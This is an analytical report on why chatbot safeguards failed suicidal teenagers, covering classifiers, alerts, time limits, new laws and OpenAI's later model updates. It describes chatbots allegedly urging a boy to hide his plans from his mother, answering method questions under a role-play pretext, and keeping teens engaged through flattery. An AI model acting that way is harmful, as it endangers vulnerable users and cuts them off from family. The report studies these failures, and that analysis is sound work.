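The company might avoid most false alarms by acting only if the classifier flags a user in two separate conversations. If the two results are independent, the classifier would flag both conversations for 81% of the people in danger, or 1,215 people, but for only 0.01% of everyone else, or about 100 people. More than nine in ten alarms would then be real.

The results are not independent, because whatever caused the first false alarm is often still there the next day. A crime novelist, a student nurse and a man whose wife killed herself may each set off the classifier repeatedly. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of users who are in no danger on any single check. If 1% of those users are like these three, and the classifier flags each of them half the time, they account for half of all the false alarms from that check.

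| Flags required | People in danger found | False alarms if flags are independent | False alarms if 1% of safe users keep setting off the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in one check | 1,350 | 9,985 | 9,985 |
| Two, in two checks | 1,215 | 100 | 2,521 |
| Three, in three checks | 1,094 | 1 | 1,248 |

In the last column, a second flag raises the share of alarms that are real from 12% to about a third. That would cut a human reviewer's work by two-thirds, but the share is still far below the 92% expected if the flags were independent.

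A classifier that misses someone once also tends to miss them again. The table assumes that each check has an independent 90% chance of catching someone in danger. But a boy who writes only about "coming home" may get past the classifier every time, so checking him ten times would add little.

A simple count of flags is also misleading for heavy users. Adam Raine and ChatGPT allegedly exchanged 650 messages a day near the end. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of messages would produce about 45 false flags a week for someone in no danger, about twice the weekly number that OpenAI's classifier allegedly raised for Adam by April. The messages that scored above 90%, and what he plainly wrote in them, are therefore much better evidence of danger than the total number of flags.

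Previous suicide attempts and self-injury are the strongest predictors clinicians have, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, and most AI systems have no access to a person's medical history. But Adam told ChatGPT about an attempt on March 22 and described more over the next five days. A record of those attempts alone would have been a better reason to act than a count of hundreds of flags.

### Ending or pausing the conversation

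Adam Raine's parents believe that ChatGPT should end conversations when suicide or self-harm comes up, according to BGR's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Contributed To Their Teenage Son's Suicide*. Any chat company could have built that feature in 2024, since it needs only a classifier and a way to close the chat. It would have stopped ChatGPT from continuing the conversation after giving Adam a hotline number.

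Many clinicians would object to a chatbot ending the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz describe research by Santos and colleagues, in which four licensed mental health professionals helped define what a good reply to someone in crisis should contain. Their list includes acknowledging the risk, showing concern, naming specific resources and inviting the person to keep talking. Few of the six chatbots tested consistently invited further conversation. In related research by Judd and colleagues, an open-source model became less likely to do so as users gave more signs of suicide risk.

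Other experts think a chatbot should not have this role with teenagers. In November 2025, the nonprofit Common Sense Media, working with psychiatrists from Stanford, rated the risk of using chatbots for teenagers' mental health support "Unacceptable". It objected that follow-up questions, personalization and flattery keep teenagers talking to the chatbot even in an acute crisis.

OpenAI hosted the workshop for which Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer, and the company has an interest in the view that chats should continue. But the research they cite for that view comes from outside OpenAI. Both groups want the person to reach human help, but they disagree about whether the chatbot can be trusted to get them there.

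A pause could satisfy some of each side's concerns. After a user plainly states suicidal intent, the app could suspend role-play and refuse all questions about methods, whatever reason the user gives. It could allow only a short conversation aimed at connecting the user with a person. This resembles QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), an approach that crisis hotlines use and ordinary people can learn. The helper asks directly about suicide, persuades the person to seek care and refers them to it. One expert whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted asked whether a chatbot might do the same. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can do it reliably, and a model that has spent months playing a boy's lover would be poorly suited to the task.

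The conversation also has to lead to something better than a phone number. In a study at a pediatric clinic, adolescents with depression and anxiety were significantly more likely to use mental health services if a clinician introduced them directly (a "warm handoff") than if the clinician sent an electronic referral. This finding is about whether young people started care, not whether they survived, and families who got an introduction may have differed from the others. Still, a hotline number in a chat is even less personal than an electronic referral.

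Some people will not call a hotline. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, they may not know that hotlines exist, or may fear that a call will bring the police or an involuntary stay in a psychiatric ward. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. The number of referrals a chatbot makes is therefore a poor measure of how many users reached anyone.

### Time limits, break reminders and memory resets

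A time limit requires a clock and a user account, so both companies could have introduced one well before 2024. It works even when the classifier misses every warning sign, and it can reduce a user's total exposure to the chatbot.

Adam averaged 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land's summary of the lawsuit. A one-hour daily limit would have removed almost three-quarters of that time. If his dangerous conversations had shrunk in the same proportion, he would have received about a quarter as many dangerous replies. But a teenager limited to an hour a day may spend it talking about dying instead of asking homework questions.

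The experiments on long conversations give only modest support for limiting their length. Replies to a persistent user got worse within a few turns, which is too soon for any practical limit to help.

Break reminders are milder, because the user can dismiss them. OpenAI had added them to long ChatGPT sessions by October 2025 but did not report whether people took the breaks. An unnecessary reminder does little harm. But "time for a break?" would be a strange reply to a boy who has just written that he wants to die, unless another safeguard also responded to what he wrote.

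ChatGPT users could already turn memory off when Adam was using it, but a company could also delete harmful entries automatically. For example, it could delete the note that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline" and keep the note of his age.

The evidence for a full reset is weak. Shortening GPT-4o's context made little measurable difference in the *DelusionEval* replays, and a reset would also erase any record that the user had described a suicide attempt the day before.

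### Reviewers, parents and trusted contacts

A human reviewer can notice things a classifier misses, such as a reply that sounds caring but asks a boy to hide something from his family. OpenAI had staff looking for fraud and other abuse in early 2025, so the method was available. But at ten minutes each, reviewing the 11,335 alarms from one million users would take 1,889 hours a week, or about 47 full-time reviewers, and 700 million users would require roughly 33,000. Requiring repeated alarms, reviewing minors' conversations first or raising the alarm threshold would greatly reduce the workload, but would also miss some people in danger.

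Review also takes time. OpenAI aims to finish it within an hour for Trusted Contact, its alert feature for adults. During the review, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the person they chose and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way.

These limits protect privacy but create gaps. The user has to choose a contact in advance, the contact has to accept within a week, and either can withdraw. Someone who has told nobody but ChatGPT about wanting to die may have no reason to name a contact.

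Alerts to parents can cover teenagers who would never choose a contact. Software for messaging a parent was common in 2024, but the Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI was still planning its parental controls in August 2025.

The clinical argument for telling a parent is strong. People who live with a teenager can put dangerous things out of reach, which no chatbot can do. Clinicians call this "means restriction", and Saltz and Leibowicz list it among the evidence-based ways to protect someone, along with connection to family and friends. This doesn't show that automated alerts save lives, but it does show what a parent could do after receiving one.

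A false alarm does more harm when it goes to parents than when it appears only in a chat window. If a company checked a million teenagers every week with the classifier from the earlier example and alerted parents after every flag, nearly 10,000 families a week would receive a false alarm. If the mistakes were independent, 41% of the families with no cause for concern would get at least one in a year. If the same teenagers kept triggering them, fewer families would be affected, but their parents might learn to ignore the alerts. Having a person read the conversation before an alert goes out would help with both problems.

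Teenagers may also stop confiding in the chatbot. Saltz and Leibowicz note that users expect privacy when they write about suicidal thoughts, although chatbots generally lack the legal protections that cover medical records. Clinicians have a duty to break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, but they work under professional rules that they can explain to the patient. A gay teenager whose parents don't know he is gay may fear an alert to them more than he values the help. An alert to a school counselor or another trusted adult might be safer for him.

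Calling the police is the most drastic measure and needs the most certainty. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement. People with experience of such interventions had told them that these can go badly, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Sending officers automatically would be reckless when there are roughly seven false alarms for every real one.

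### Age limits and users who go elsewhere

A service can apply an age limit without working out who is suicidal. If it keeps out everyone under 18, its chatbot cannot give a 14-year-old a dangerous reply, even if its safeguards fail. Both companies could have set such a limit before 2024.

The hard part of an age limit is checking users' ages. Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide* reports that the Raines want a court to order age verification for every ChatGPT user. A company has to check adults too in order to identify the children, which can mean collecting identity documents from people who want to talk anonymously about their health. Estimating age from how someone writes avoids that but sometimes gets the age wrong. A strict limit would also take away the homework help that brought Adam Raine and Mathias Habib to ChatGPT.

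A teenager can also switch to another chatbot. Roughly 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion at least once, according to Common Sense Media figures in the Los Angeles Times. In the 2026 tests by Liao and colleagues, Character.AI's characters produced several times as many harmful replies as GPT-5.5. If a restriction on ChatGPT sent a suicidal 15-year-old to one of those characters, he might be worse off. Users can also download some models and run them without any outside safeguards.

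This argument is weaker when a restriction applies to every major service, and for teenagers who came for help with chemistry rather than a companion. Some would move to another chatbot, but others would not replace the one where their conversations had gradually turned to suicide. How many would do each is unknown.

### What New York and California now require

New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol that includes reasonable efforts to detect suicidal messages and refer the user to a crisis service. The Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a related section, requires reminders that the user is not talking to a human, and took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The attorney general can enforce the law, according to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's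 *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*.

California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), imposes similar duties and some extra ones for users the company knows are minors. A second law, named after Adam Raine, goes further. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

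| | New York's companion law | California, SB 243 | California, SB 1119 (the law named after Adam Raine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In effect November 5, 2025 | Signed October 13, 2025 | Signed September 10, 2026 |
| Response to suicidal messages | Reasonable efforts to detect them; crisis referral | Published protocol to prevent harmful content; crisis referral | Safety plans, mental health resources and alerts to parents |
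| Time | Notice at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | For known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break | Time limits for minors |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | Possible legal liability for failing to act |

Neither New York's provisions on suicide and notices nor SB 243 requires a company to end a chat, have a person review it or tell a parent. The law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that SB 243 doesn't specify how a company should find out a user's age. Because the law's extra duties apply only when a company knows the user is a minor, a company that avoids finding out has fewer duties.

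From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The figures will show whether a service makes referrals at all, which would have been useful to know about Character.AI in 2023, but not what else the chatbot wrote or whether anyone called a crisis line. A company with ChatGPT's record in the Raine case could look diligent by reporting more than 100 referrals for a single user.

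Whether SB 243 covers ChatGPT is also uncertain. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasted general-use models such as ChatGPT with apps marketed as companions. But the law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. Given how ChatGPT wrote to Adam, a court could well find that ChatGPT fits the definition.

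The 2026 law's requirement to alert parents could send false alarms to many families. If companies are liable for missed warnings but not for needless ones, they have a reason to set a low threshold for alerts. Much will depend on whether companies may have a person check an alert before it goes out, and how quickly that person must act.

Courts could order further changes. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026) draws on litigation over tobacco and drugs to argue that money damages alone are unlikely to make chatbots much safer, and that lasting change usually also requires court orders on how a company behaves. Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the families, helped write it, so the paper partly reflects what plaintiffs want from the courts.

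### The measures applied to three deaths

All three boys wrote plainly about suicide well before they died. An alert to parents after such a message would have gone out in September 2023 for Sewell Setzer, about five months before his death. For Adam Raine it would have gone out by March 10, 2025, about one month before he died, and for Mathias Habib on March 30, 2026, 23 days before he died.

For Setzer, an effective age limit would have applied even earlier, in April 2023, when he had just turned 14. A crisis banner would have appeared in September, but it might have added little to the hotline suggestion he got from the therapist character.

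An alert to his parents looks more promising. If they had received one in September, the therapist who saw him late that year could have asked about suicide and the app from the first session.

Safeguards that started only in the last conversation probably would not have worked. Setzer wrote about coming home, so a classifier reading only his final messages might have labeled them as romance. He died moments after the chatbot's reply, too soon for a reviewer to intervene. A session limit would not have applied because he had just opened the app after five days without his phone. Clearing the chat's history might not have helped, because the Daenerys chatbot had answered a similar line with "come home" months before. Only a restriction already triggered by his earlier, plainer messages could have stopped the role-play in time.

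Adam Raine's record shows more points at which known measures might have helped. In December 2024, the classifier allegedly flagged only two or three of his messages a week. An alert then would have required a low threshold, which would also have flagged many teenagers who were in no danger.

By March 10 he was writing so plainly about preparing an attempt that any serious system of review or parental alerts should have reacted. That was at least eleven days before the attempt he described on March 22. If questions about methods had already been locked, his excuse about a character would not have worked on March 21.

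With an alert, his mother would also have known even if he had followed ChatGPT's March 27 advice to keep things from her, and she could have searched his room.

A three-hour break reminder might never have appeared, because Adam's 3.7 hours a day were an average and he could have spread them over dozens of chats. On the last night, blocking the reply to his 4:33 a.m. photograph would have withheld ChatGPT's assessment, but the classifier reportedly scored the image at zero. His text was explicit enough to trigger an alert, but by then an alert could have saved him only if a reviewer had acted immediately and a parent had woken up and read the message.

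Mathias Habib began using ChatGPT in 2023, when he was 13 at most. An effective minimum age of 18 would have kept him out. Few other measures would have reacted to the philosophical conversations that began in January 2026. A daily time limit might have shortened them, but their length is unknown.

At about 2:10 a.m. on March 30, he allegedly asked whether he should end his life. That question should have triggered a crisis referral, a switch to a safer model and a review, all technically possible by then. His request on April 22 to schedule posts for after his death should have triggered all three again, but with much less time for anyone to reach him.

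By 2026, OpenAI already offered alerts to parents, but Mathias's parents would have received them only if they had linked an account to his, and his father says the family was not worried about ChatGPT. SB 243 covers companies that serve users in California, but does not make clear whether it protects a boy using the same service in Lebanon. Trusted Contact came out 15 days after Mathias died, and at 15 he would have been too young to use it.

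## What the fixes made since 2025 show

If the safeguards failed because companies had left ready-made tools unused, they should have improved soon after companies started using those tools. If nobody knew how to keep a model safe through a long conversation, progress should have been slow and patchy. This test is imperfect because companies work harder on a problem when they face lawsuits over it, and because OpenAI had better models in 2026 than in 2024. But some changes came much faster than others, and those differences help explain why the safeguards failed.

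| Date | Change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls with self-harm alerts | System around the model |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI starts moving sensitive chats to safer models | System around the model |
| October 3, 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5 | Better training |
| November 25, 2025 | Character.AI's deadline for ending open-ended chat for minors | Restricted access |
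| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Restricted access |
| May 7, 2026 | OpenAI launches Trusted Contact | System around the model |
| May 14, 2026 | OpenAI describes safety summaries and new training on risk that builds over time | System and training |

### Alerts and rerouting

OpenAI released the parental controls about five weeks after its August admission. A parent who links their account to their teenager's can change the teenager's settings but can't read the conversations. If software and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message and push notification, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

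None of this required new discoveries about language models, and the company made the change quickly, which supports the lawyers' claim that it could have alerted Adam Raine's parents. Making the alerts dependable has been harder. Chakarian reported that some alerts never reached parents, and the Pulitzer Center described a review team too small for its work. Neither problem has much to do with how a model behaves late in a long conversation.

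Rerouting is a less clear case. OpenAI already had reasoning models in early 2025, but sending Adam's chats to them would have helped only if they responded better to a suicidal teenager.

### The October 2025 model update

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the October 3 version of ChatGPT's default model with the version from August 15. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) OpenAI chose difficult conversations and counted the replies that broke none of its rules:

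- Requests for self-harm instructions: from 80.5% to 89.0%
- Talk of self-harm intent: from 87.4% to 93.3%
- Unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot: from 50.7% to 97.6%
- Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania: from 27.3% to 92.6%

OpenAI did not yet have the last two tests when it released the August version, so the largest gains came on problems it had only just begun to measure. Unsafe replies on emotional reliance fell from about 49% to about 2% between the two versions, which were seven weeks apart. This suggests that the problem was solvable, and OpenAI could have started measuring it earlier.

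The automated scores may overstate the improvement, though. OpenAI said it uses its written guides to good replies both to train the model and to track its performance. A model can learn to satisfy the guides without becoming equally good at helping people. When clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, they found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. Both reductions are substantial, but the second is much smaller than in the automated test, where undesired answers about emotional reliance nearly disappeared. The two tests compared the new model with different older models, which could explain some of the gap.

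The figure of over 95% reliability in long conversations came from a new set of difficult examples based on real situations. OpenAI also compared the two versions in long conversations where users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. The October version was safer, and its safety "holds up better over long conversations".

That comparison is the closest these OpenAI publications come to measuring erosion. It implies that the August version performed worse as conversations got longer, and that a short period of retraining reduced the decline. This is evidence against the strongest form of the technical view, at least for plain requests, but it doesn't show that the same training would have worked as well on GPT-4o.

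OpenAI also estimated that, in live use, replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards became 65% less common. It introduced the new model and other safeguards over the same period, so the figure can't show how much the training contributed.

Some of the improvement was lost in the next version, GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI reported in November performed slightly worse on mental health. By then, the company's tests typically used very long conversations that already contained bad replies from older models, a demanding check on whether a model repeats mistakes from earlier in the conversation.

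### Character.AI's limits and the end of GPT-4o

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by November 25. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. Teenagers could still use the characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos.

The change came two years after Juliana Peralta's death and 13 months after Megan Garcia sued.

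Defenders of the technical view can also cite this decision, because a company that knew how to make its characters safe for teenagers would have had little reason to give up those users. The 2026 tests by Liao and colleagues, in which Character.AI's characters still gave many harmful replies, support that reading. A 14-year-old who got past the age check could get similar replies. Restricting access did not require the company to make its characters safe for children, so it could have taken this step in 2023.

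OpenAI was technically able to retire GPT-4o sooner than it did. It removed the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because users complained. Many of them missed the model's warmth, which the Raines' lawyers say drew Adam in. OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

By late October, OpenAI knew that clinicians had found the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide than GPT-4o. It kept offering GPT-4o for more than three months after publishing that result, which was a product decision because a better model was already available. Rerouting should have moved many dangerous chats to a safer model, but only if the software detected them.

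### How a safety summary works

Trusted Contact extended the alerts to adults who nominate someone to receive them. OpenAI had raised the possibility of such a feature in August 2025, but it took more than eight months to arrive, compared with about one month for the parental alerts. Even a tool that needed little new science could be slow to arrive.

The safety summaries carry warnings from one chat to the next. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT on Monday that she wants to die. On Thursday, in a new chat, she asks for help finding her cat a permanent home. From OpenAI's description, the system would work roughly like this:

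1. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about Monday's conversation.
2. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, apart from the general memory that personalizes ChatGPT's replies.
3. On Thursday, the system supplies the note to ChatGPT if it is relevant to a serious safety concern.
4. ChatGPT, which OpenAI has trained to use such notes, reads the request in that light. It might ask how she is before it says anything about the cat.

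Each step can fail. The system may not recognize Monday's message as serious, the note may expire before Thursday, or ChatGPT may read the note and still reply with a cheerful list of animal shelters.

In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A fair number of notes could still have been flawed, since the accuracy average would be the same if a third of them scored 3 and the rest scored 5. The averages also cover only the notes that the system wrote, so they don't measure how often it failed to write one when it should have. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, which suggests that the added caution did not make everyday use worse.

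ChatGPT already had a memory feature in early 2025, so it could have stored a crude warning note then. The newer work was training the model to use the note carefully, without treating every later request as an emergency.

### An improvement of 50% from what?

OpenAI tested the May updates on conversations that imitate high-risk situations. In long single conversations, it reported that "safe-response performance improved by 50%" for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, it reported gains of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

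The company gave no rates from before or after the updates. If a 50% improvement means that the share of safe replies rose by half, two invented starting points show how much is missing:

| Safe replies before | Safe replies after | Unsafe replies per 100, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 80, then 70 |
| 60% | 90% | 40, then 10 |

OpenAI could describe the result in either case as a 50% improvement. In the first case, ChatGPT still fails most of the time, and unsafe replies have fallen by only an eighth. In the second, they have fallen by three-quarters.

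The share of safe replies can't exceed 100%, so a share that grew by 50% can't have started above about 67%, and one that grew by 39% can't have started above about 72%. On this reading, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of the tests in long single conversations, and GPT-5.5 Instant had been failing at least 28% of the tests across conversations. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the highest possible starting shares drop to 50% and 61%. A higher starting share is possible only if the company meant that unsafe replies fell by 50%, which isn't what it wrote.

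OpenAI had been clearer in October, when it published both the earlier and later scores for requests for self-harm instructions. The score rose from 80.5% to 89.0%, which can be described as an 11% gain in safe replies or a 44% cut in unsafe ones. Readers can calculate either figure from the published scores.

### How 95% in October fits with a 50% gain in May

A model that is already 95% reliable can't become 50% more reliable on the same test. The two results must come from different tests or different definitions of reliability.

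The most likely explanation is that the May test was harder. OpenAI's October comparison of long conversations used plain requests for instructions, while the May test used requests that were alarming only when read with earlier messages, as with the woman and her cat. A model can be good at refusing plain requests after 200 turns and still miss ones that depend on context. If that is what happened, the October update dealt with much of the weakness that OpenAI had admitted in August, and the May update was an early attempt to fix a harder problem.

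OpenAI's choice of test cases may also affect the failure rates. The company has described building several tests around cases that its existing models get wrong, so a new test tends to start with a low score. A failure rate of a third or more on such a test would be weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use.

Testing only on conversations that an earlier model failed can also make an update look better than it is. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of failing any test conversation, and the tester runs 1,000 and keeps only the 300 or so that it fails. If the tester runs the same model on those 300 again, it will pass about 210, so its score will rise from zero to 70% without any change to the model. A tester can avoid this error by rerunning the old model on the selected conversations and comparing the new model with that result. OpenAI did not say in its May post whether it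 had done this.

ChatGPT may also have gotten worse between October and May, as the small decline in GPT-5.1 Instant might suggest, but that alone could hardly explain a fall from 95% to 67%.

### Scores that rise and fall with each new model

OpenAI has since published results from a test in which a second model plays a difficult user and responds to whatever ChatGPT writes. The score is the share of ChatGPT's messages that follow OpenAI's safety policies. The table gives the self-harm scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) and *GPT-5.6* (August 2026).

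| Model | May report | August report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6% | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | – | 91.1% |

GPT-5.3 Instant's score fell by almost 11 points between the two reports. OpenAI warns that it changes its tests and graders and may score a later version of an older model, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

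Even within a column, the results do not improve steadily. The June update did very well, with an unsafe message rate of 3.3%, but the rate tripled to 9.9% when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it for paying users in August. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression but released the model anyway because it had seen no rise in undesirable replies during live trials. It said it would investigate the difference. On a separate set of difficult self-harm examples for users under 18, the same model scored 98.7%.

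OpenAI's next model lost about half of what the June update had gained, even though the company had every reason to protect that result. This loss is the best evidence since 2025 for the technical view. Training that works on one model evidently doesn't carry over automatically to its successor.

The release decision also lends some support to the design view. OpenAI had seen the score before it released the model. That same month, it was also preparing to give free users unlimited text chats, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. Live trials are a reasonable check, but dangerous conversations are rare, so a short trial may include too few to reveal a change.

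These scores don't measure whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, because they average all of ChatGPT's messages. A model that fails only at the end of a conversation can get the same score as one that fails evenly throughout. OpenAI also runs its evaluations without the safeguards around the model, so a feature such as the safety summaries can't improve the result.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) addresses the problem of scattered warning signs more directly. It describes tests, run with and without information from earlier chats, in which usually no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI reported significant gains on all of them. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna showed no significant change from their predecessors on the test with the simulated user, so they may not have reversed GPT-5.6's decline.

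Outside evidence, such as the *DelusionEval* replays, also suggests that the newer models are better than GPT-4o, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's figures. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi reviewed OpenAI's published scores for that model and saw no improvement on self-harm or mental health. The eight states that sued in October 2026 allege that some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to get around and that OpenAI tests too little before each release, Bernard and Hendrix reported.

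None of these tested the safety summaries. To test them, an outside team would need to hold several separate chats in the ChatGPT app itself, because testing through developer software would probably bypass the feature.

### What Mathias Habib's death can show

Mathias Habib died on April 22, 2026, more than six months after the October update. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law, call ChatGPT's safeguards insufficient.

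His death can't show that the fixes failed overall. If 1,000 people a week had been getting dangerous replies before October, and OpenAI's estimated 65% reduction applied to them, 350 a week would still be getting them. Any of their families could truthfully say that the safeguards had not worked, while people helped by a better reply don't appear in lawsuits. OpenAI's averages also can't show that ChatGPT answered this boy well.

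The case is a better test of some fixes than others. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o in February, so the replies Mathias allegedly received on March 30 almost certainly came from a newer model. Rerouting should also have been available.

It is less clear whether he benefited from the work on risk that builds over time. On April 28, six days after he died, OpenAI wrote that it had already improved how ChatGPT recognizes subtle warning signs across long conversations, but it didn't say when. His philosophical chats are a possible example of the change's limits if it was in place by March; otherwise, they are an example of the danger it was meant to address.

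In the early hours of March 30, by contrast, he allegedly asked directly whether he should end his life. A model doesn't have to connect faint signals to recognize the risk in that question. If the reply the family quotes was ChatGPT's answer to it, a model released after the October fixes failed on the kind of plain message that safeguards have handled best. OpenAI's records should show whether ChatGPT sent a different answer first, and which model he was using.
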